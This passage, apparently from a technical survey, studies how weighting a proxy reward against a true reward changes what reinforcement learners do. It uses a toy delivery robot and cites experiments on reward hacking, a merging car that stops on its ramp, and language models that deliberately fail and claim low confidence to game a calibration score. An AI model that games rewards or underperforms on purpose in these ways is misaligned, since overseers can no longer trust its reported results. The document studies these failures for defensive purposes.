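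π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β).

Training therefore multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For a one-off choice between two policies under the blend, this gives

log-odds of the new policy = log-odds under the reference + (w(L + G) − L)/β.

The width of the transition is 4.4β/(L + G), as with entropy, but the reference policy shifts its midpoint. Suppose β is 0.1 and the robot's original policy takes the detour only 1% of the time. The robot reaches even odds of taking the detour at w = 0.49 instead of 1/3. If the original policy took the detour 99% of the time, even odds would come at w = 0.18. Keeping the weight below the w* computed for the exact optimum can therefore still lose true return if the model starts out with a habit that the proxy rewards.

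### More training on the same reward

Training for longer on a fixed reward can also lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues explain this using steepest ascent through the occupancy polytope, in which the policy's occupancy measure always moves in the direction that raises the training reward fastest. In the interior, that direction is parallel to the projected training reward, so true return rises at first if the projected angle between the training and true rewards is below 90°. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it turns and follows the part of the reward's direction that lies along the face. True return may then keep rising or start to fall.

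We can follow this path for the robot, starting from a policy that tosses a fair coin at every decision:

| Blend weight | True return at the start | At the boundary | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 9.09 | 9.55 | 10 (Direct) |
| 0.40 | 9.09 | 9.36 | 9 (Detour) |
| 0.55 | 9.09 | 8.34 | 0 (Linger) |

At weights of 0.30 and 0.40, the path first reaches the edge between Direct and Detour, where the robot never stays at the checkpoint. The proxy does no harm up to that point, because both rewards favour less staying. The path then turns towards Direct at 0.30 and towards Detour at 0.40. At 0.55, the angle between the blended reward and the true reward is above 90°, so the true return falls from the first step.

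The weight w determines which policy training ends at, and the pressure determines how far the learner gets toward it. Raising w from 0.30 to 0.40 lowers true return by a full point if training runs to the end, but by only 0.19 if it stops at the boundary. Stopping at the boundary gives a higher true return than finishing at w = 0.40, but a return 0.45 lower at w = 0.30. At weights below the first harmful one, enough further training recovers any true return lost along the way.

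The path can also spend a long time near the boundary. If the learner moves at a speed equal to the slope of its training reward, then at w = 0.55 it takes about 40 times as long to travel along the edge to Linger as it does to reach that edge. Someone who stopped training soon after the learner reached the edge would measure a true return of about 8.3 and might believe that training had converged.

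Karwowski and colleagues prove that the slope, meaning the gain in training reward per unit of distance, never increases along a path of steepest ascent. If a later stretch were steeper, moving straight toward its far end would have been a steeper choice earlier, and that move was available because the polytope is convex. Their stopping rule therefore halts training once the slope drops below the threshold from their Theorem 1, which is sin θ times the length of the projected reward.

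If the designer knows the exact angles, the rule stops the robot at the boundary at both 0.30 and 0.40. The boundary is the best point on the path at 0.40, but stopping there is premature at 0.30. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true return but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Real algorithms don't follow straight lines through the polytope. Müller and Cayci study natural policy gradient, which measures the size of each update by how much it changes the action probabilities. They show that when the method runs in continuous time with a separate parameter for each state and action, stopping at time t gives the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty of coefficient 1/t towards the starting policy.

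For the robot at w = 0.40, this path is curved. True return still rises, from 9.09 to about 9.24, and then falls to 9, but the peak is lower than under steepest ascent. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) analyses a related method that moves through the polytope directly. This method also converges exponentially, at a rate that depends on the geometry of the linear program.

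### When one parameter controls several states

All of this assumes that the learner can change its behaviour in one state without affecting its behaviour in any other. A neural network generally can't, because the same parameters determine its actions in many states. Two simplified controllers for the robot show how much this matters.

Suppose the robot can't tell Start from the checkpoint, so it must deliver with the same probability in both. Let x be its probability of not delivering. Its achievable occupancy measures no longer fill the triangle. They form a curve from Direct to Linger, defined by

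η(direct) η(stay) = η(move) η(leave).

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that restrictions of this kind generally become polynomial equations on the occupancy measure. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) treats the search for the best such policy as maximising a linear function under polynomial constraints. The return is still a dot product, but the set of possible occupancy measures can be curved, so the optimum need not be a deterministic policy.

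For this robot, the best x is 0 up to w = 1/3. Between there and w = 0.4975 it is

x = (10/9)(1 − √(1/w − 2)),

and above that it is 1. The optimal policy therefore slides continuously from Direct to Linger, even with exact optimisation and no entropy bonus. At w = 0.40, the true return is 9.54, which is higher than the 9 that an unrestricted robot would get.

Now suppose the robot can tell the two places apart, but a single number x sets both its probability of moving at Start and its probability of leaving the checkpoint. At x = 0 it follows Direct, and at x = 1 it follows Detour. The slope of the blended return is 21w − 10 at x = 0 and 1.2w − 0.1 at x = 1. For every weight w between 1/12 and 10/21, moving x slightly away from either end lowers the blended return, so both policies are local optima.

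Gradient training then finds whichever local optimum lies on its side of the dip between the two. If a designer slowly raises w while training continues, the robot stays with Direct until w = 0.48 and then switches to Detour. If the designer lowers w again, the robot stays with Detour until w = 0.08. The weight at which behaviour changes therefore depends on whether w is rising or falling, which cannot happen with exact optimisation in the polytope unless policies tie.

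A KL penalty on its own may also fail to smooth out the jumps when the model can't represent the exact optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this case. If the penalty's weight β is small, any gain in the rate of valid answers outweighs almost any departure from the original model. A language model can easily concentrate on a single valid answer, but it may be unable to spread probability correctly over all of them. The paper therefore makes a qualitative prediction, which it doesn't prove, that the model will collapse towards a few answers as β decreases.

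### Policies that take the weight as an input

Some recent systems train one network for all weights. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the network receives the weights as an extra input and a user can change them after training. If the network is built from the usual continuous components, its action probabilities are a continuous function of w, so it can approximate a jump closely but not reproduce it exactly.

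A policy that stops short of the optimum may still be learning from targets that jump. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many deep reinforcement learning methods for multiple rewards optimise a linear blend of those rewards at each gradient step, including some that appear not to.

These networks vary widely in how well they respond to the weight. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained these networks on three video games with three rewards each. They tested 30 evenly spaced combinations of weights and calculated the rank correlation between each reward's weight and its return. In *Tetris*, all three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In *Snake* they were 0.96, −0.16 and −0.66, and in a team battle game they were 0.74, 0.52 and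 0.06.

Even a perfect policy can produce a correlation below 1, because the exact optimum changes in steps and gives the same return over whole ranges of weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues did find some returns that levelled off. The strongly negative value is harder to reconcile with exact optimisation, because the optimal policy's return on a reward can't fall when that reward's share rises and the others keep their proportions. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the design of the reward with the negative correlation. Whatever the cause, the network was probably far from optimal at some of the weights.

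A network may also have had little training at a given weight. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a technique that replaces the weights requested during an episode with the trade-off the agent achieved. A simulated hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps achieves much the same trade-off every time, so the network trains on a narrow range of weights. Outside that range the network is extrapolating, so its behaviour there is weak evidence of where the critical weights are.

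Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) avoid the jumps in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* by changing how the rewards are combined. Their score depends mainly on the reward with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value. They prove that the best combination of returns is then unique and, as long as no weight gets too close to 0, varies Lipschitz continuously with the weights. In a test with four states and 100 combinations of weights, linear blends gave only corners of the set of achievable returns, while the new score also gave points between them.

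Their training method multiplies each action's probability by e^(Q/α) in every round, where Q is the action's current value and α sets the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In a table-based version, the policy remains continuous in the weights after any finite number of rounds if it starts continuous and gives every action some probability. Under a linear blend, if the robot always leaves the checkpoint and starts with even odds at Start, its log-odds of taking the detour after k rounds are k(3w − 1)/α. The transition around w = 1/3 narrows in proportion to 1/k and becomes a jump only as k goes to infinity.

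Kubo and colleagues also built a neural version. On eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, its average rank among six methods was 1.75 for how much of the range of trade-offs it covered, compared with 4.25 for linear blending. These ranks don't measure continuity, and the proofs don't extend to neural networks. Designers still have to test whether a trained network changes gradually, jumps or gets stuck near a critical weight.

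## What have experiments found as the proxy's share grows?

Finding critical weights by experiment would require training the same learner at many closely spaced weights, repeating the runs to separate real jumps from luck, and measuring the true return every time. None of the experiments below does all of this. Some vary the optimisation pressure or the size of the learner instead of the weight, and those that vary the weight mostly try only a few values. True performance often falls when a proxy is given more weight, sometimes abruptly, but an abrupt fall can have causes other than a switch between optimal policies.

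### Blended proxies in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues ran a large experiment to measure how often a proxy first helps and then harms as optimisation pressure grows. They generated four kinds of decision process: square grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff along one edge, processes with random transitions and up to 512 states, and trees in which half of the leaves end the episode and the others lead back to the root. For each process they drew two random rewards and set between 10% and 90% of the entries to zero. They used one reward as the true reward and ten blends of the two as proxies.

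They then optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly exact optimisation, and recorded the true return each time. This gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of them, the true return rose and then fell. The results were similar whether they limited the pressure with an entropy bonus or by choosing actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their optimal values.

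To measure a drop, they scaled the true return from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, then compared its highest value at any pressure with its value at full pressure. Their printed formula makes drops negative, but drops are positive in their text and plots. To find what causes larger drops, they varied one property at a time in separate sets of random processes.

| Property | Correlation with the size of the drop |
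| --- | --- |
| Projected angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 |
| Share of zeros in the rewards | −0.09 |
| Discount | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Randomness of the transitions | 0.03 |
| Number of states | −0.01, not significant |

Most of these correlations are very weak. The angle accounts for about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop, a loose link like the one for the delivery robot's proxies. Each of the other properties accounts for less than 1%. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but it accounts for only about 0.4%. The angle predicts slightly better when the drop begins. The true return tends to peak earlier when the proxy is further from the true reward, with a correlation of −0.34.

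The 19.3% figure doesn't measure how many blends were past their first harmful weight. A blend can have a poor optimal policy without showing a drop, because a learner that starts out worse than that policy may improve steadily until it reaches it. The figure also depends on which blends, environments and rewards the experiment included.

The study varies pressure for each blended proxy and doesn't chart the weights at which the optimal policy changes. Its results at the highest pressure could have given a rough plot of these jumps for each environment, with ten points along the range of weights. Karwowski and colleagues describe a switch in one example with two states and two actions. When the angle passes a threshold, training ends at a different corner of the polytope, and the drop in true return appears.

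### Abrupt changes in more capable learners

An earlier experiment kept the reward fixed, changed the learner, and also found sudden drops in true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. As the networks grew, the true reward fell on five of the nine proxies. On four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain size, which they call a phase transition.

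In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a motorway. The true reward favours short average journeys, and the proxy favours high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed went up, because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but the stationary car's passengers never arrived. The delivery robot behaves similarly when it stays at the checkpoint.

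Four of the nine proxies closely resemble a blend, because they contain the right components in the wrong proportions. Only one of the four, which penalised lane changes too little, lowered the true reward in Pan and colleagues' summary of results. The other three gave too little weight to acceleration in traffic, the health costs of the epidemic, and smooth movement in *Riverraid*, respectively. But in a separate test of training time, the true reward under the *Riverraid* proxy rose at first and then fell. A proxy that looks harmless as networks grow can therefore become harmful with longer training.

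Most of the proxies, including several that lowered the true reward, were clearly positively correlated with it. The correlation was weaker among trained agents' policies than early in training, but still high.

The proportions within each proxy stayed fixed, so these phase transitions are not critical weights. The two can still be related, because a more capable learner can find policies that a weaker one can't, and the best policy within its reach can change suddenly even if the reward doesn't. For example, when the delivery robot's direct route was closed, at some weights it lingered only if it planned exactly.

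Researchers later found both gradual and more abrupt changes in language models. Karwowski and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues, in a 2023 study, optimised language models against learned reward models. True performance rose and then fell, and the effect was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies models that stop exploiting a flaw in their reward, start solving problems properly, and later go back to exploiting the flaw. One test capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each training update. Lowering this cap from 50 to 10 in steps of ten consistently made both models tested go back to exploiting the flaw sooner. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct never went back, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still did. Limiting the reward for correct answers resembles raising the proxy's share,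 but the experiment measures when the change happens, not how the final true return depends on a weight.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes why reward hacking might grow with capability. A proxy gives the same score to many different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, and training pushes models towards whichever is easiest to produce. This is a hypothesis about the trend that Pan and colleagues observed, and it doesn't predict where a sudden change would occur.

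### A small change to one of several rewards

Xu tested whether a small change in reward can cause a large change in a trained model. Xu trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model that processes text and images, on three classes of prompts (safety, human values and general requests), each with its own reward model.

The experiment compared three trained models. The second differed from the first only in its slightly modified safety reward model. The third used the same reward models as the first, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that people had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports large differences between the first model and each of the others on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data.

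This is weak evidence for a jump. Xu shows the benchmark scores only in a chart and doesn't quantify the change to the safety reward, so we can't compare the size of the change in scores with the size of the change in reward. Each condition also had only one trained model. Xu notes that random sampling during training commonly makes results differ from run to run, so two models trained on identical rewards might also have differed.

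The training also included a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). This penalty should make the optimal policy change continuously, though perhaps very steeply, so the experiment couldn't have shown a true discontinuity. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

### Training runs at several weights

In *SCRIBE*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) ran the experiment that most closely matches the blend R_w. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to solve problems using tools such as a Python interpreter. Another language model scored the intermediate steps. This process reward had weight w, and the reward for the final answer had weight 1 − w. They tried four values of w and left all other settings unchanged.

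| Test | Untrained model | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 89.1 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| AIME25 | 43.3 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 33.4 |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 33.0 | 33.3 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 29.9 |

All three scores are highest at w = 0.3, and at 0.7 they are all lower than before training. We would expect this rise and fall if the learner needs some proxy reward. But four points are too few to show whether the fall is a jump or a steep slope. Tool use drops most between 0.3 and 0.5, while both mathematics scores drop most between 0.5 and 0.7, so the results don't show a single critical weight. The sweep also has no run at w = 0.

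Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, with and without a process reward for each turn. When the process reward had a constant coefficient of 0.5, it kept rising during training while outcome scores and the share of completed tasks declined. The model trained with this reward reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. It did worse than a model trained on outcomes alone on three of the four kinds of task. It did better only on the longest tasks, on which models trained on outcomes alone averaged more than 60 turns.

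Many other sweeps vary a penalty on answer length. Here correctness is the true reward and brevity is the dense proxy, although users may value brevity for its own sake. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several kinds of penalty at different strengths on three models. Accuracy was often highest at a medium answer length. On the AIME 2024 mathematics test, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% without a penalty, using over 12,000 tokens per answer. With the best penalty, it scored 24.7%, using about 6,600.

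An exact optimiser could not have gained accuracy from a length penalty. Nohara and colleagues found that for models with longer answers, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual attempts differed from it more often. For two of the models, however, shortening the answers only reduced accuracy on the harder AIME 2025 test. Nohara and colleagues plot accuracy against answer length rather than against the penalty, which could hide a jump. If a slightly stronger penalty suddenly made answers much shorter, the plot would show only a gap between two points.

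Two more sweeps suggest gradual changes. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) lowered a length penalty from 1.0, and answers lengthened smoothly while performance improved and then levelled off. *ExpThink* (2026) varied the reward for answers that are correct but too long. When this reward was 0, the same as for a wrong answer, the model learned to give very short answers and lost accuracy. Higher rewards restored the accuracy in stages.

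*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports a much sharper change. Its reward combined a bonus for short correct answers with a penalty for length in incorrect answers, and the penalty coefficient was set to 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Every run with a positive penalty coefficient eventually collapsed, meaning the model's reasoning became very short and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. A coefficient of 0.01, one-thirtieth of the bonus's coefficient, caused collapse by step 800.

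Training can also combine several proxies. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards a model for using relevant evidence from a long document and penalises it for repeating distracting passages. Training on accuracy alone gave an average score of 78.5. Adding only the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.3, lowered the score to 72.0, but adding the same penalty with an evidence reward of 0.1 raised it to 81.3. Whether a proxy's weight is harmful can therefore depend on the other terms in the reward.

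| Source | Coefficient | True outcome | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and Ferraro | Process reward's share: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | AIME25: 51.7, 63.3, 51.7, 33.4 | Rise and fall; too few points to identify a jump |
| Zhao and colleagues | Process reward: 0, 0.5 | Longest tasks: 0.201, 0.239; lower on the other three kinds | Too few points |
| Nohara and colleagues | Length penalty: various strengths | Often highest at medium length | Gradual when plotted against length |
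| *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* | Length penalty: from 1.0 downwards | Improves, then levels off | Smooth |
| *ExpThink* | Reward for long correct answers: 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | Partly recovers at 0.3; MATH-500 is 82.2 at 0.5; most scores are 2 to 7 points higher at 0.7 | Apparently gradual; few points |
| *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* | Length penalty on wrong answers: 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | Collapse at every value above 0 | Jump between 0 and 0.01 |
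| *Copy Less, Ground More* | Distractor penalty: 0.1, 0.3, with evidence reward at 0.1 | 78.4, 81.3 | Too few points |

The robot experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, described earlier, are also inconclusive, because neither identified a weight at which more proxy reward suddenly did harm.

### Why the coefficient may not be the real weight

Many of these language models learn from groups of answers to the same prompt. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *LEAD* (2026) points out that this can cancel the coefficient on a length penalty.

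Suppose a model gives four correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the penalty is λ for every 100 tokens. The rewards are

1 − λ, 1 − 2λ, 1 − 3λ and 1 − 4λ.

Their average is 1 − 2.5λ and their standard deviation is about 1.12λ. After normalisation, the four answers have advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The coefficient λ has disappeared, so a penalty of 0.001 pushes the model towards short answers as strongly as a penalty of 0.1. At λ = 0, all four advantages are 0. The training signal itself therefore jumps as soon as the penalty becomes positive. (In practice, programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which smooths the jump over extremely small values of λ.)

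The coefficient also cancels when all the answers in a group are wrong and only their lengths differ. This may explain the collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, where even the smallest penalty caused it and a larger one didn't always cause it sooner. If so, the jump comes from how training rescales rewards, not from a critical weight in the original blend. In groups with both correct and incorrect answers, the coefficient doesn't cancel completely, but *LEAD* notes that the component with the greater variance tends to dominate.

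A sharp fall can also happen because training fails. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models to turn written descriptions of processes into formal models, with separate rewards for syntax, meaning and practical usefulness. The syntax score was 0.926 with equal weights, but dropped to 0.662 when the syntax reward's share rose to 60% and the other two split the rest equally. Under exact optimisation, raising a reward's share in this way can't lower its return, so the drop must come from the learning process. Nohara and colleagues also had a run that failed because of numerical instability but succeeded when they restarted it with the same settings. One bad result in a sweep is therefore not enough to locate a critical weight.

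Limits on what a model can do are another explanation. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once a strong length penalty makes answers shorter than the model needs to solve the problem. In that case, the penalty could shorten answers gradually and still cause a sudden loss of accuracy.

### A threshold known before training

One experiment compared rewards that theory had classified in advance. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trains models to state how confident they are in their answers. A model can earn a good confidence score by deliberately failing and reporting that it is almost certainly wrong. The paper labels a logarithmic score as hackable in this way when its coefficient is 1, and as non-hackable when its coefficient is 1 / ln 202, where 1/202 is the lowest confidence a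 model could state.

We can reproduce this threshold by supposing that a correct answer with stated confidence q earns 1 + c ln q, and a wrong one earns c ln(1 − q). The coefficient c is then the weight ratio ρ. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, an honest attempt earns on average

p − c H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the two outcomes. Deliberately failing and stating the lowest confidence earns c ln(201/202), or about −0.005c. Failing therefore pays once c exceeds

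p / (H(p) − 0.005).

| Chance of answering correctly | Coefficient above which failing pays |
| --- | --- |
| 1/202 | 0.189 |
| 10% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 1.6 |

The coefficient of 1 / ln 202 is just below the lowest threshold, 1 / ln 201. But with a coefficient of 1, a model gains by failing on any question it has less than about a 64% chance of answering correctly.

The training results mostly matched the classification. The hackable scheme based on squared errors lowered the accuracy of both Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), while the hackable logarithmic scheme lowered only Qwen's. Training with the non-hackable scheme produced no such exploitation. As accuracy fell, the models generally declined to answer more often, which is an easy way to fail on purpose. Gemma's result under the logarithmic scheme is consistent with the theory, because a learner may not find the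 policy that earns the most reward.

These results don't include accuracy at many values of c, but the calculation suggests that an ideal learner's average accuracy over many questions could decline smoothly as c rises, even though its behaviour on each question changes in a single jump. Each question has its own critical coefficient, which depends on how likely the model is to answer it correctly. If c rose slowly, the learner would abandon the hardest questions first and easier ones later.

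## How can a weight be chosen when the critical weights are unknown?

The confidence reward had a formula simple enough for its threshold to be calculated before any training. In most tasks, designers can't calculate the critical weights, because they would need complete knowledge of both rewards and a model of the environment. But they can usually measure the true return of a few policies, and even a few measurements rule out some weights.

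### What a few evaluated policies reveal

Suppose the designer knows the policy with the highest true return, perhaps from a small test version of the task. Call its returns T* and P₀. A second policy, with returns T and P, overtakes it in the blend once the proxy return it gains, multiplied by ρ, exceeds the true return it loses. Any such policy with P above P₀ therefore gives an upper bound on the first harmful ratio:

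ρ* ≤ (T* − T) / (P − P₀).

If the robot's designer has found only Direct and Linger, the bound is 10/11, so w* is at most 10/21. Finding Detour lowers the bound to 1/2, so w* is at most 1/3. The threshold is the smallest of these ratios over all policies, so a new policy can lower the bound but never raise it, and a weight that looks safe may not be if some policies are undiscovered. A weight tuned with a small model may therefore be unsafe for a larger one, which may find policies that the small one missed.

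Measuring a policy's returns is more informative than testing more weights. Tests of the robot at several weights between 1/3 and 1/2 do not reveal the drop at 1/2, but measuring both of Linger's returns once is enough to calculate that Linger overtakes Detour at that weight.

The bound holds only if the reference policy is the best one. If the designer uses the coin-tossing robot as the reference instead, with a true return of 9.09 and a proxy return of 1.41, Detour overtakes it at w = 0.13. But Direct is still optimal at that weight, so 0.13 is not an upper bound on w*. Measurement error also affects the bound, which could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.43 if the designer's estimate of Detour's loss is off by up to half a point in either direction.

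The true return lost never exceeds ρ times the proxy return gained, so a designer can choose a safe weight without knowing which policies exist. The robot's proxy reward is at most 2 per step, so with a discount of 0.9 no policy can have a proxy return above 20. A designer who will accept losing half a point of true return can therefore set ρ to 0.5/20, which makes w about 2.4%. This method requires no policy evaluations, but the resulting weight is far below the real threshold of 33% and may be too small to give much help to a learner that needs it.

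### A floor on the true return

A designer can also avoid choosing a weight by setting the lowest acceptable true return, c, and maximising the proxy return subject to that minimum. This adds one linear constraint to the linear program over the occupancy polytope.

With a floor of 9.5, the robot's best policy is an equal mixture of Direct and Detour, which has a proxy return of 1. The robot can follow this policy by tossing a coin at Start. No blend weight makes it the only optimal policy, because it is optimal only at w = 1/3, where it ties with every other mixture of the two.

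The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the constraint and maximise

P + λ(T − c).

For a fixed λ, this objective has the same optimal policies as the blend with ρ = 1/λ, or w = 1/(1 + λ). At the solution, λ is the rate at which the proxy return falls as the floor rises.

| Floor on true return | Best policy | Proxy return | λ | Matching blend weight |
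| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Direct | 0 | 2 or more | up to 1/3 |
| 9.5 | 1/2 Direct, 1/2 Detour | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 9 | Detour | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| 6 | 2/3 Detour, 1/3 Linger | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |

As the floor moves, the best returns change continuously, but the matching weight stays at a critical value across ranges of floors. The solver finds this weight, so the designer doesn't need to know it in advance.

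Beutler and Ross used this multiplier in 1985 to study finite decision processes with long-run average rewards and one constraint. They proved that some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else. Luo and Pappas extend the idea to non-linear scores that combine several objectives. If the score always improves when one objective improves and the others stay the same, the best policy mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives.

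A learning algorithm usually finds λ by trial and error, raising it when the true return is below the floor and lowering it when the return is above. With a floor of 9.5 and an exact solver, the robot alternates between Direct when λ is above 2 and Detour when λ is below 2. The last policy is always one of them, so the designer has to keep both and mix them. If the steps in λ are too large, λ can also fall below 1, and the robot lingers until λ rises above 1 again.

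The method needs repeated measurements of the true return during training, which the designer may be unable to make, and a floor that the robot can reach. At the start of training a learner seldom succeeds, so its true return is below any useful floor and λ keeps rising. This takes weight away from the proxy just when the learner depends on it most. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. That is partly fair, though people may find it easier to name an acceptable number of failed deliveries than a value of w.

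### Lowering the weight during training

Another option is to train with a large proxy weight at first and lower it to 0 later. The final reward is then the true reward alone, so the proxy doesn't bias the optimal policy, even if the proxy isn't potential-based. But this only helps if the learner can still move away from the policy it learned under the large proxy weight.

Suppose the robot has learned to linger and leaves the checkpoint on only one step in 1,000. After the weight drops to 0, it spends an average of 1,000 steps there before its first delivery. If it never leaves, it earns 0 in every episode and has no reward to learn from.

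Even a learner that keeps trying both options can carry the old proxy weight with it. In the table-based method of Kubo and colleagues, each round adds (3w − 1)/α to the log-odds of taking the detour if the robot always leaves the checkpoint. With even odds at the start and a changing weight, the log-odds after k rounds are

k(3w̄ − 1)/α,

where w̄ is the average weight over all the rounds so far. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on the average weight, not on the final one. If the designer lowers w steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 rounds, the average is 1/2 and the robot still prefers the detour when w reaches 0. It needs another 500 rounds on the true reward just to return to even odds. If w starts at 1/2 instead, the average is 1/4, and the robot already prefers direct delivery at the end of the schedule.

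It can also matter whether the weight goes all the way to 0. The robot whose single parameter controls both decisions keeps taking the detour until w falls below 0.08, so it would still take the detour at the end of a schedule that stops at 0.1.

*AlphaCNOT* reports success with this approach, switching from a dense reward to a reward for success alone. When the hardware allowed gates between all pairs of qubits, the switch came halfway through training. On 5-qubit circuits, models trained only on the dense reward averaged 8.42 gates in a single attempt, while those trained in two phases averaged 8.16. The optimal average was 8.01, so the second phase removed more than half of the excess gates.

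The gain depended on search. Before choosing a gate, the program simulates possible continuations, and *AlphaCNOT* varied how many simulations it could run.

| Simulations per decision | Gates, dense reward only | Gates, dense then sparse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (search switched off) | 9.63 | 9.59 |
| 10 | 8.37 | 8.17 |
| 50 | 8.35 | 8.11 |
| 100 | 8.32 | 8.05 |

Without search, the change of reward made almost no difference. Search may have mattered because its simulations let the model find shorter circuits than those it had learned in its first phase, which gave the sparse reward something to reinforce. The change didn't help in every case, since with 8 qubits and the best of 100 attempts, the dense reward alone did slightly better, at 20.11 gates against 20.62.

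For hardware that allows gates only between certain pairs of qubits, training switched away from the dense reward after 80% of the run, and circuits then became 9% to 15% shorter on average. No comparison models kept the dense reward to the end, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

This method doesn't require knowing any critical weight, but the learner must succeed fairly often by the time of the switch and still explore afterwards. The designer also has to tune the timing of the switch.

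### Stopping before the proxy does harm

Instead of changing the reward, a designer can limit how far training pushes towards its optimum. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues does this by halting training before the gain in proxy return per unit of distance through the polytope falls below

sin θ × ‖MR_proxy‖,

where θ is an upper bound on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward. If this gain never rises along the training path, the policy at which the rule stops has the best worst-case true return of all the policies on the path. (Their printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round and would stop at once.)

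The rule applies to a blend as it does to a pure proxy. At w = 0.40, the robot's path reaches the edge between Direct and Detour at a true return of 9.36 and then turns towards Detour. The angle between the blend and the true reward is 62°, and any bound above 32° stops training at the edge. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 25° would let training continue, and the true return would fall to 9. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the bound is too small, the rule may do no better than ordinary training in the worst case. A bound that is too large is safe but can stop training too soon.

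Even with an exact bound on the angle, the rule stops the robot too soon at w = 0.30, where continuing to Direct would raise the true return. The rule would allow this move only if the designer could guarantee an angle below about 8°, but the actual angle is 22°. The same move would lower the return under some other true reward within 22°, and the rule has to protect against that case too.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the share of the true reward lost by avoiding every drop varied widely between environments. The average loss was about 44% in grids with a cliff, 41% in grids with a rewarded path, 30% in other grids, 20% in trees and 10% in processes with random transitions. The median loss was over 40% in the cliff grids but only about 0.1% in the processes with random transitions, where a minority of runs account for most of the average.

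The rule also needs occupancy measures, and in a large environment the designer can only make noisy estimates of these from simulated episodes. If the designer can obtain the true reward through expert judgement or some other costly method, they can estimate the angle directly. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop in true return is essential, because ordinary training often reaches a higher true return.

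### Staying close to a policy that people trust

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the angle with a correlation. They start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and assume that the proxy and true rewards have correlation r > 0 over the state-action pairs the base policy visits.

To see what the correlation guarantees, we can rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Under the base policy the remainder averages 0. Under a new policy its average can move away from 0, but by no more than √χ². Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the old ones:

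χ² = Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a)² / η_base(s, a) − 1,

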